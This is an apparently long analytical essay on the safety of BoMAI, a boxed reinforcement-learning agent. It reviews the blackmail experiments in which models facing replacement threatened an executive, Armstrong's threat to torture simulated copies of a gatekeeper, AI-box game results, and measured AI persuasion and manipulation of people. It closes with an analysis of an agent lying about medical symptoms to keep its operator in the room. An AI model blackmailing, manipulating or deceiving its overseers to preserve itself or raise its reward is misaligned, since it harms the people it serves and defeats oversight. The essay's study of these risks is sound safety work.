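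In one version, the model faced both replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. No model did so when it faced neither replacement nor a goal conflict. Explicit instructions against this kind of behaviour reduced the rates, but not to zero.

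These rates come from a scenario that the researchers designed to leave the model few other ways to protect its goal, with the compromising facts in plain view, so they don't estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic knew of no such case outside its simulations. All of these models are also well behind the current ones.

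The models threatened to reveal an affair, which they could do by sending an email, when they could have invented a catastrophe instead. This choice is the most useful detail for BoMAI, and it fits Cohen and colleagues' second argument, that the most credible threat is unlikely to be the largest. The sealed room would have made the threat much less credible because the models couldn't have sent the email. The experiment counted the threats that models sent but didn't test whether they carried them out after a refusal.

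### Torturing copies of the gatekeeper

A boxed AI could carry out some threats without help from anyone outside the box. Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of advanced AI, described one in a 2010 thought experiment. A gatekeeper, the person who decides whether to release a boxed AI, has refused and is about to leave. The AI then threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each one for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. It says every copy will start in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and only those that refuse to release it will be tortured. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box. Armstrong also asks readers to consider the case where the AI is known to be trustworthy.

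The threat works through the gatekeeper's uncertainty about who he is. If there are $N$ copies whose experiences match the original's exactly, and he thinks he is equally likely to be any of them, then

$$P(\text{he is the original}) = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

With three million copies, the gatekeeper's chance of being the original is about one in three million. A gatekeeper who cares mainly about his own future seems to face almost certain torture if he refuses. The philosopher Adam Elga had already defended this way of dividing belief in a paper about Dr. Evil, a villain who learns that somebody has duplicated him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to surrender.

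Many readers told Armstrong that they would destroy the AI at once, and that this would prevent the threat from ever being made. An AI that can copy a person perfectly can also predict that person, so it would know that the threat would only get it destroyed. But the AI might also commit itself to threatening everybody regardless of how they respond, and then the advantage seems to go to whoever makes a commitment known first. A related proposal was to refuse all blackmail but accept trades that benefit both sides. This sounds sensible, but nobody in the discussion could derive it from a worked-out decision theory.

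Others doubted that the AI could simulate the gatekeeper, because it has talked to him only through a text terminal and has very little information about his brain. But a copy wouldn't need to be accurate, since a simulated person with false memories would have no original to compare himself with.

Another objection was that the torture would be pointless. Once the gatekeeper has refused, the AI gains nothing by using its computing power to torture him, and he could never check whether it had. Armstrong's version with a trustworthy AI rules out this objection by stipulation. Some readers then argued instead that an AI willing to make such a threat would be a disaster for everybody if it got out, so a decent person should refuse even if it meant being tortured.

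BoMAI's operator could receive the same message with a demand for full marks instead of release. The operator would find it easier to give in, since typing a row of ones doesn't put the world at risk. But BoMAI could not choose to carry out the threat. Its algorithm fixes what it computes, and its only actions are strings on a screen. None of these actions starts a simulation, and it has no spare computing power to run one. It would print the threat if it predicted that the operator would believe it, and after a refusal it would continue the same kind of calculation as before.

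### Suffering inside the world-models

That calculation might itself contain suffering, whatever the operator types. In the 2019 discussion, the commenter cousin_it asked how the agent would know to avoid running internal simulations that contain lots of suffering. Cohen replied, "It does not", and said such a feature would have to be added. He invited suggestions and later awarded the question a $20 prize.

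The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name "mindcrime" for moral harm done by an AI's own internal processes. According to Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, this could happen without malice. An agent trying to predict people needs models of them, and the best model of a person may be detailed enough to be a person. Even a rough model of the operator could have experiences of its own, as a different person would.

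Arbital also gives a reason for doubt, which is that an efficient program might never represent one specific human. It could instead work with probabilities over the many people who fit the evidence. Those computations could still add up to something conscious, and nobody knows where the threshold lies. Arbital's example of an unrealistic extreme is Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that runs a vast number of possible simulations and keeps those that match the evidence. BoMAI descends from that method, and its exact form would be close to the extreme.

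BoMAI's planning makes the problem worse, because it compares cruel messages along with the others before choosing one to send. If its model of the operator is detailed enough to feel anything, then predicting how the operator would respond to a threat means frightening the model. The agent might reject the threat because it would earn less reward, and send the real operator a polite and useful answer. The operator would not know about the rejected messages and could not bargain to prevent them, because no reward they could type would change how the agent plans.

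One proposed remedy is a "nonperson predicate", a test that classifies each program as either definitely not a person or uncertain. An AI would run only programs in the first group. The test may classify harmless programs as uncertain, but it must never clear a person, and it still has to clear programs complex enough to be useful. Bogdan Butnaru, a commenter on Arbital's page, pointed out that a sufficiently elaborate test might itself create a person while examining a program.

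Adding such a test to BoMAI could also undermine its theorems, which assume that the true description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses. That description includes the operator, so a test strict enough to exclude every program that might contain a person could exclude it too.

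## What the AI-box experiments show about a person facing a boxed AI

Cohen and Dai disagreed about how easily BoMAI could hack its operator, and neither could test their view. The closest thing to a test is a game that people have played since 2002. One player pretends to be an AI locked in a computer, and the other, the gatekeeper, decides whether to let it out. They talk only by text. Gatekeepers usually start out certain that they will refuse, but some have let the AI out.

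### The rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, invented the AI-box experiment to settle an argument. People kept telling him that a dangerous AI would be harmless in sealed hardware with only a text channel to its programmers. He thought an AI much cleverer than a human would persuade the programmers to let it out, but the people he argued with thought they could always refuse. So he offered to play the AI for at least two hours against people who disagreed with him, and to pay them if he failed.

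The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum length. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set. The gatekeeper has to keep talking to the AI for the agreed time and can't destroy it before then. They may resist in any other way, including dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. The AI player may lie, and also decides the results of any test of the AI, so if the AI offers a cancer cure, the gatekeeper can't declare that it killed the patients. Real bribes and threats aren't allowed. Tricking the gatekeeper into releasing the AI doesn't count as a win, because the gatekeeper must release it knowingly and willingly.

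Afterwards, the players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because anyone who read a transcript could say that they wouldn't have fallen for that particular argument.

### Who got out

Yudkowsky won both of his games in 2002. People then offered him stakes of thousands of dollars, and by his own account he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

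The best-documented later player is Tuxedage, a member of the forum LessWrong. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013 and won his second about seven months later, against SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had never lost. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, he counts two wins, but one was a game he played as the gatekeeper, in which he talked the AI player into giving up. In late September he reported two more losses as the AI, and a later update adds a win and puts his record at three wins and three losses. The games he describes match that record only if it includes his win as gatekeeper, so he seems to have won two of his five games as the AI.

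A more recent gatekeeper, Datawitch, described losing to a housemate called Ra in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* (2024).

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Length | AI released? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | at least 2 hours | yes |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | at least 2 hours | yes |
| later | Yudkowsky | three others | larger sums | not published | once in three games |
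| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | not known | about 6 hours | no |
| by 5 September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 for a release | not published | yes |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 for a release | 2.5 hours | no |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | anonymous | $300 to play, $750 for a release | 5 hours | no |
| by 30 December 2013 | Tuxedage | anonymous | not known | not published | yes |
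| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | none | about 4 hours | yes |

The AI got out in six of these eleven games. It got out in all four games where the gatekeeper is known to have had $40 or less at stake, but in only one of the five with larger stakes. The gatekeeper in that game later said they had meant to be indifferent to the money and were curious about the methods. They thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anybody with a real outside motive to win.

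That may be right, but money wasn't the only difference. Alexei had also negotiated a rule that let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the fictional world. The anonymous winner credited Tuxedage's published descriptions of his earlier games, and might well have given in without them.

The players were bad at predicting the results. SoundLogic put the AI's chances at 1%, or 10% after hearing about earlier games. Alexei said 2%, the anonymous winner said less than 1%, and Datawitch considered losing impossible. Two of these four released the AI, and the other two said they had come close. Tuxedage had given himself a 90% and an 85% chance of winning the two games he lost that September. If BoMAI's designers were choosing operators, they would learn very little from a candidate's confidence in their own ability to resist manipulation.

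Some gatekeepers who held out still suffered emotionally. Leotal never released the AI, but he found the game emotionally wrecking and doubted he would be a gatekeeper again. After the SoundLogic game, Tuxedage spent nearly as long making sure SoundLogic was all right as the two had spent playing. These gatekeepers were volunteers in a game with a known end, playing against a person who cared how they felt afterwards.

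SoundLogic also changed his mind about the release after a fair bit of thought. He said he had gone through a "let the AI out of the box phase" that lasted quite a while. A temporary change like this in an operator would be enough to raise BoMAI's reward, because rewards typed during the episode still count if the operator later regrets them.

### Why the results give no rate

The eleven games are far from a random sample, and even if they were one, they would be compatible with a true release rate anywhere from about 23% to 83% (a 95% confidence interval). Tuxedage said in September 2013 that, as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, out of a great many games, though he later added a link to one more win. Most of those other games left no write-up. Someone who commented on Datawitch's account had once won as gatekeeper but hadn't reported it because the result seemed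 predictable, and wondered how many others had done the same.

The bias could be large. Let $w$ be the true share of games that the AI wins, $a$ the chance that somebody publishes an AI win, and $b$ the chance that somebody publishes a gatekeeper win. The share of AI wins among published games is then

$$\frac{wa}{wa + (1-w)\,b}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI wins 5% of games, and that people publish 80% of its wins but only 10% of its losses. AI wins would then make up about 30% of the published record. This bias toward publishing wins should be smaller within Yudkowsky's and Tuxedage's own records, since both reported their losses.

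The players selected themselves too. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and Tuxedage chose the highest bidders for his September games. Several gatekeepers paid to play to find out what could move them, which isn't quite the same as wanting to win. One AI player's account, *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, mentions a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter there said that anyone who prepares a stock refusal and sticks to it will just be bored for two hours.

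Because the logs are secret, outsiders can't tell why a gatekeeper gave in. Commenters on Datawitch's account suggested that some might release the AI so that other people would take AI risk more seriously. Such a result would be little evidence about whether a real AI could get out. One commenter proposed having a trusted reader check each log and report only a few facts, such as whether the AI player had offered a real bribe. Tuxedage had already done something similar. Leotal read the SoundLogic log and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous gatekeeper's win. Both checkers came from the same small community as the players, but outright collusion seems unlikely, and Yudkowsky is unlikely to have arranged to lose.

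Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but one honest release is enough to refute the claim he was arguing against, that no text could ever change a determined person's mind. The persuaders were human, so the games probably underestimate what a machine could do, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI more persuasive than skilled people across 18,978 conversations. The games don't show that boxing an AI is pointless, and one of the gatekeepers who released Yudkowsky still supports boxing.

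### Language models as prisoner and guard

Most versions of the game with language models have set one model against another. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) had models play a prisoner and a guard who exchanged 19 messages. The prisoner's goal was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape, and the guard's was to keep order. Human annotators judged whether the prisoner had succeeded. The researchers tried five openly available models and dropped two that kept confusing their roles.

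| Model | Yard time won | Escape won | Escape never attempted | Escape won when attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 65% | 3% | 91% | about 37% |
| Command-r | 51% | 5% | 68% | about 16% |
| Orca 2 | 23% | 7% | 48% | about 12% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, using unrounded figures and assuming that both cover the same conversations. The low overall success rates for escape partly reflect the fact that most prisoners with that goal never asked. Those who asked succeeded far more often than the overall rates suggest, though for Llama 3 this rests on only a handful of attempts. Even so, every model's guard granted yard time more readily than escape, by a factor of roughly two to three. Most successful requests for yard time came early, within the prisoner's first three messages in 87% of Llama 3's successes and 84% of Command-r's.

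These models are very old, and a model told to act as a guard is a poor stand-in for a person with a job to do. Newer models can also detect that they are in an experiment, which may change how they behave. In an informal recreation of the AI-box game from October 2025, copies of Claude played both parts. The copy playing a researcher interviewing a new AI inferred, before the conversation began, that it was supposed to role-play a person being manipulated.

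### A release and a row of ones

BoMAI would want yard time, so to speak. It has no use for release, and asks only for higher numbers.

| | AI-box game | BoMAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI wants | release | the highest possible rewards until the episode ends |
| What counts as success | a knowing and willing release | any number the operator types, for whatever reason |
| What giving in costs | a catastrophe in the story; in reality some pride and at most a modest sum | a wasted session and misleading scores |
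| Whether the human may leave | only after the agreed time | at any moment |
| How long the talk lasts | two to six hours, usually once | *m* timesteps per episode, over many episodes |
| Who else can see | nobody, unless both players agree | nobody during the episode, unless the designers add a monitor |

*the ai box box* describes the game as involving one isolated person, a single action, and a context that favours the AI. BoMAI's operator is just as isolated, but their job is to score the AI's answers. They may not notice their mistake if they type 0.9 when an answer deserved 0.6, whereas a gatekeeper knows exactly which sentence they must never type. Someone who would never release an AI could still score it too generously if it had charmed them, so a perfect record as a gatekeeper would be only weak evidence that a person is suited to the operator's job.

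Critics of the game often complain that its stakes are pretend, since every gatekeeper knows that no superintelligence will get loose. This is a serious problem for predicting whether people would release a real AI. It matters less here, because an operator who types a 1 doesn't give up much either. We can probably learn more from the games about reward than about release, although Yudkowsky designed them to test release.

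BoMAI's task is harder in one respect, because a single lapse by the operator gains it very little, whereas the AI player needs only one. In the earlier ten-step episode, an operator who types 1 once instead of 0.6 raises the agent's total from 6.0 to 6.4. To get most of the available reward, the agent needs a lasting influence, like SoundLogic's phase.

The operator's freedom to leave should also change the agent's methods. An AI player can make the gatekeeper miserable without driving them away, because the gatekeeper has promised to stay. But BoMAI loses every remaining reward if the operator leaves, so it would probably gain more from being liked than from causing distress. The distress that gatekeepers reported is therefore weak evidence of how BoMAI would treat people.

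The operator would face the agent far more often than any gatekeeper has. Datawitch thought four hours was exhausting and asked readers to imagine doing it as an eight-hour shift every day. If an operator has a chance $p$ of giving in during any one session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of giving in at least once in $n$ sessions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2% and 50 sessions, this comes to 64%. Real sessions wouldn't be independent, because operators might learn to resist or might wear down, and BoMAI would have a longer record of each operator to learn from.

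No published game shows whether it would help to have a second person watch the operator, as Cohen suggests. Datawitch thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy, and a commenter added that a gatekeeper with an audience has a strong reason not to be the one who gave in. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers among the variants for others to try, but said he didn't have time to run anything so complicated.

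### Whether the AI in the game is boxed

By the standard of BoMAI's design, the AI in these games isn't really boxed, because the gatekeeper is in the outside world throughout. The AI's words reach that world as soon as they appear on the screen, while the AI still has something to gain there. Cohen made essentially this argument in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, when Dai asked whether the proposal to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge was benign in the paper's sense. Cohen said no, because either debater would have a reason to get the human to create another AI that would take over the world, replace the human and declare that debater the winner. Dai then suggested putting the debaters and the judge in a room with a door that ends the episode when it opens. Cohen replied that this was most of the way to his own design.

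Once BoMAI has settled on a benign world-model, persuading the operator to release it would not increase its reward, so it has no incentive to try, however persuasive it is. This answers the worry behind Yudkowsky's games. But the sealed room doesn't stop BoMAI's words from reaching the operator. If an ordinary person can, just by typing, get someone to do the one thing they had resolved not to do, the operator has reason to worry about a far more capable agent that seeks only reward.

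However, BoMAI might not yet have a benign world-model in its early episodes. The operator could then be in the gatekeeper's position without knowing it, and BoMAI could use tricks that don't count under Yudkowsky's rules.

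## Measured persuasion by AI, and how isolation changes it

The AI-box games can't show how often a machine would persuade someone to release it, because the players selected themselves and mostly kept the logs secret. Controlled experiments avoid both problems. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk to a persuasive AI and compare them with a group who didn't. They measure something milder than release from the box, usually a change of opinion after about ten minutes of text chat.

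### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults for the largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average condition moved people 9.4 points further than the control group. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved them 11.8 points further. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word persuasive message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

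*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders who had strong reasons to win. One group was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. None of the 318 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In a test with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

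Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. The fading would do little to protect BoMAI's operator, who types the reward within minutes of reading the text.

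*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found no consistent difference between models and people. Results varied greatly with the topic and set-up, and interactive conversations were more persuasive than single messages. The 2026 experiments used live conversation and stronger models, which may explain why their results favoured AI more clearly. Those models are no longer the best available.

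### Being talked into a wrong answer

The operator's job is to judge whether an answer is good, and a quiz comes closer to that than questions about political opinions do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some participants worked alone, while others chatted with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human partners earned money when they succeeded in persuading.

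| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude's misleading arguments lowered that by about 15 points, so roughly one in five answers that would have been right became wrong. With human persuaders, about one in nine did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, lowered accuracy by a similar amount when it argued for wrong answers, but its comparison with humans is weaker because it relies on the human persuaders from the first experiment.

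At the start of the quiz, people followed Claude's advice about 13 points more often than they followed the humans', but this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker had confidently resisted one of these arguments, they followed Claude's later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Confidently resisting a human partner's argument for a wrong answer made no significant difference. This is encouraging for the operator, but Claude was told to mislead on randomly selected questions, whereas BoMAI would choose when to mislead. If being caught once reduced its later rewards in the episode, its world-model could take that into account.

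Researchers at Google DeepMind tracked how often a model used manipulative tactics, which none of the experiments above did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as getting someone to support a policy, favour a risky investment fund or prefer a particular food supplement. In one condition, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. In another, they gave it only the goal and a warning not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

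The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. In conversations about public policy, instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's minds on policy, and both were more effective than the cards.

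Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, while disparaging outsiders and raising doubts about the person's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, since a model might turn to guilt because the person is already resisting. Still, they fit the earlier suggestion that BoMAI would gain more from being liked than from causing distress. Gemini was working from a list of tactics and had no way to learn which ones worked. An agent that learned from its rewards would presumably drop the tactics that failed.

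### What made the models persuasive

The number of factual claims seems to matter most. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies in their 2025 experiments, and the most effective was telling the model to provide facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

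The 2026 experiments support this explanation. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. It then did no better than debaters whom the researchers had coached for eight hours on how the AI had beaten them. Because the restriction changed length and speed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

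Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were broadly accurate, but the share for the March version of GPT-4o dropped from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on facts. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be why the models were more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because a model that has to make many claims runs out of true ones.

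In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers were almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. This kind of persuasion is hard to classify, because giving someone thirty true and relevant facts respects their judgment, but giving them thirty claims in ten minutes, a third of them false, when they have no means of checking, comes close to bypassing it.

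Liu and colleagues offer a partly different explanation, which is that Claude owed some of its advantage in their quiz to using more words expressing total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". The 2026 experiments didn't reproduce that result, since the AI used fewer such words than the humans. Confidence may matter more in a short quiz, where participants have little else to judge by.

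### The levers available to BoMAI

BoMAI sees only typed text and rewards, but it keeps the record from every episode. The table shows what it could do with each persuasive factor that researchers have measured. The figure for long, fast replies comes from the 2026 experiments, and the other figures come from the 2025 experiments.

| Lever | Measured gain, in points | BoMAI's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
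| A larger model | about 1.6 for each tenfold increase in training compute | the theoretical agent has no limit on computing power |
| Picking the reply with the best predicted effect | 2.3 for open models, about 0.6 for leading commercial ones | this is how the agent works |
| Arguing with many facts | 2.3 over a plain instruction to persuade | it would learn to do this if it raised the score |
| Long, fast replies | 4.2 over an AI held to human length and speed | limited by the maximum length of each string |
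| Personal information | 0.4 | a long record of one person's replies and scores |

Picking the best reply is a small working version of BoMAI's planning. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model.

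BoMAI compares every possible sequence of texts, so it is tempting to multiply that gain by some enormous factor. Suppose the true effects of the drafts follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predictions are perfect. The expected effect of the best of $k$ drafts is then

$$\mu + c_k\,\sigma, \qquad c_{12} \approx 1.6, \quad c_{1000} \approx 3.2, \quad c_{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4.9$$

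Going from twelve drafts to a million only triples the gain. With imperfect predictions the gain would be smaller, because a wider search also finds more drafts that the predictor overrates. This is some reason to doubt that search alone would produce irresistible text. But the calculation assumes that all the drafts come from the same chatbot. BoMAI would also consider texts that no chatbot would write, and nobody knows how persuasive the best of those would be.

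BoMAI would have far fewer conversations to learn from. At one episode a day, it would take 154 years to collect 56,283 of them. But it gets a score at every timestep, so if an episode had 100 timesteps, it would have 56,283 scores after about 563 episodes. The scores would come from only a few people, so BoMAI could learn a lot about those people from them but little about people in general.

The small gain from personal information may therefore be misleading. The models in the 2025 experiments had a participant's initial opinion and the reasons the participant gave for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age and party, but they did not have a year of the same person's reactions.

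### The McGill isolation experiments

In all these studies, people talked to the AI from wherever they were. The operator is alone in a sealed room, and older research suggests this isolation could matter. In the early 1950s, Western governments worried that Communist interrogators had found a way to change prisoners' beliefs. Donald Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, suspected that isolation was part of the method and offered to study it. According to Canada's History, CIA representatives attended the meeting where he made the offer, and the Canadian Defence Research Board gave him a secret grant.

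Hebb's students William Bexton, Woodburn Heron, T. H. Scott and B. K. Doane paid volunteers to lie on a cot for as long as they were willing. The volunteers wore frosted goggles and cardboard cuffs that covered their hands, and heard little except a fan. Many saw vivid images and had trouble thinking, and they became eager for anything to listen to.

The team used this eagerness to test propaganda. *Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change* (Suedfeld, 1963) describes Bexton's 1953 version. Bexton let 14 isolated people and 17 others listen to recordings arguing that poltergeists and telekinesis are real. Nine of the isolated people asked to hear the material again, but only two of the others did, although Bexton paid the others extra for each replay. Both groups moved towards belief, the isolated group considerably more.

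This experiment was small, and its results are hard to interpret because the isolated people heard more replays of the propaganda, which might have been enough to persuade them further. Later researchers also disagree about the students' initial views. Suedfeld reports that a pilot study had found them sceptical, whereas Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966), in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, describe the students in a McGill test of this kind as surprisingly neutral and note that most knew little about the subject. This matters because shifting somebody who has never thought about poltergeists is much easier than overturning a belief.

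### Attempts to repeat the result

Peter Suedfeld, then a doctoral student at Princeton, avoided the problem of replays by playing his message only once. He chose 60 students with neutral opinions of Turks. Half spent 24 hours in bed in a dark, silent chamber, while the other half spent most of the day in a library and the night in a basement laboratory. Near the end, each student heard a strong argument in favour of Turks, then a weaker one against. Suedfeld pretended the experiment was about memory.

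The isolated students became 2.5 points more favourable on a scale from 3 to 21, and the others 0.3 points. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for psychology, though with 60 people the true difference could plausibly be from 0.6 to 3.8 points. The isolated students didn't remember the message any better, but they thought more highly of it. Those Suedfeld had classed as simple, categorical thinkers shifted by 4.2 points, and the more flexible thinkers by 1.0. He replaced anyone who asked to leave early, so his results describe only people who were willing to stay.

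Myers and colleagues ran a larger study for the US Army and got a different result. They kept 45 soldiers in dark, quiet cubicles and compared them with 64 who led a normal life. After 48 hours, each man could listen as often as he liked to a three-minute recording about Turkey, chosen to contradict his opinion. The isolated men asked for more replays, as at McGill. But their opinions shifted no more than the other men's, and the isolated men with higher aptitude scores shifted least of all. The table gives simple averages of the published subgroup figures, and a higher number means a bigger shift towards the recording's view.

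| | Higher aptitude scores | Lower aptitude scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Not isolated | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The pattern by aptitude was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so it may be due to chance. The report's main conclusions still include "Increased susceptibility to influence" among the effects of isolation.

A further experiment may explain the conflict. Myers and colleagues gave soldiers what looked like a memory exercise, which repeatedly paired the names of some nationalities with pleasant words and others with unpleasant ones. Afterwards, 31 of the 114 men who answered a questionnaire identified the real purpose. Compared with the men outside, the isolated men's attitudes shifted more among those who hadn't identified it and less among those who had. Isolation seems to have made people easier to influence when they didn't notice the attempt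 and more stubborn when they did. Suedfeld's disguised message, on a subject nobody had strong views about, fits this explanation, as does the failure of the Army's one-sided recording.

Suedfeld describes an experiment that used something closer to flattery. Gibby and Adams kept psychiatric patients in darkness and silence for only four hours, then played them a tape saying that they were more likeable and worthwhile than they believed. The patients' opinions of themselves improved more than those of patients who had the isolation or the tape alone.

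### What carries over to the operator

The isolation experiments are a poor match for BoMAI's room. The operator has a screen to read and an AI to talk to throughout the session. The design doesn't require darkness, and an episode might last a few hours instead of one or two days. Boredom and a craving for stimulation probably contributed a good deal to the McGill results, and the operator would experience much less of both.

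The closer similarity is that all new information comes from one source. Suedfeld reviews theories of Communist indoctrination, including the psychologist Edgar Schein's, which holds that prisoners who hear only what their captors choose to tell them eventually adopt the captors' way of understanding the world. The operator isn't a prisoner, but can't look anything up or ask a colleague while the door is shut. Some of the AI experiments imposed a mild form of this restriction. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped some participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the charities were fictional. Neither team compared these participants with others who were free to check, so the experiments can't show how much the restriction helped the AI.

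Several differences make the operator's position worse than a participant's. BoMAI can learn from many sessions with the same person. The operator may have no prior opinion about a new cancer treatment, which would make them more like Suedfeld's neutral students than like someone defending their politics. The operator also loses very little by giving a higher score. Finally, a far more capable agent would be choosing the words, though there is no good way to estimate from the data how many points of persuasion that would add.

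The operator could, however, know exactly what the agent is trying to maximise. The Army results suggest this would help against obvious attempts at influence but do little against disguised ones. Knowing only that the words come from a machine probably isn't enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect. Expertise should help somewhat. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 with people who knew more. Participants in those experiments could also end the conversation after two exchanges, so the freedom to leave is less of a difference than it seems.

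The measured effects are also much smaller than the control Wei Dai had in mind when he said the agent would hack the operator. In the ten-step episode described earlier, an honest answer earns 0.6 at each step. If persuasion raised the operator's scores by the same 12.9 points out of 100 by which it shifted political opinions, the agent would earn about 0.73 per step, and its total would rise from 6.0 to 7.3. An agent that cares only about its score would want that gain, but the total would still be well below the 10 it would get if the operator gave it a 1 at every step.

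No experiment has measured whether an AI's influence over the scores a person gives grows over dozens of sessions, or whether the person learns to discount it. Liu and colleagues saw resistance increase over ten questions, but their model had no memory of earlier quiz takers and no practice at regaining trust. Nobody has tested an AI's persuasion in a sealed room either. Researchers could do so with current models by having people score answers of known quality, some of them shut in with the AI for an afternoon and others free to consult colleagues and the internet.

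## The door: who gains when the operator stays

An operator who feels worn down or suspicious can press the button and leave, and BoMAI's remaining rewards are then all 0. This rule makes schemes in the outside world useless to the agent, but it also gives the agent an incentive to keep the operator in the room while there are rewards left to collect.

Cohen and colleagues would use mentor-led episodes to teach the agent this rule. Those episodes would also teach it what it loses when the operator leaves.

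### An operator with symptoms

In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. The correct answer is yes, but the operator will leave if they hear it, so the agent answers no.

Suppose the episode has 20 timesteps, the operator gives 0.8 at each, and the agent answers the medical question at the fifth. If it truthfully says yes, the operator scores the answer and leaves, and the agent's total is 5 × 0.8 = 4.0. If it says no and the operator believes it, the total is 20 × 0.8 = 16.0.

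In general, let $n$ be the number of timesteps left after the answer, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward the agent expects at each of them if the operator stays. If the truth would certainly make the operator leave and the lie would certainly keep them, then

$$\text{gain from lying} = n\,\bar{r}$$

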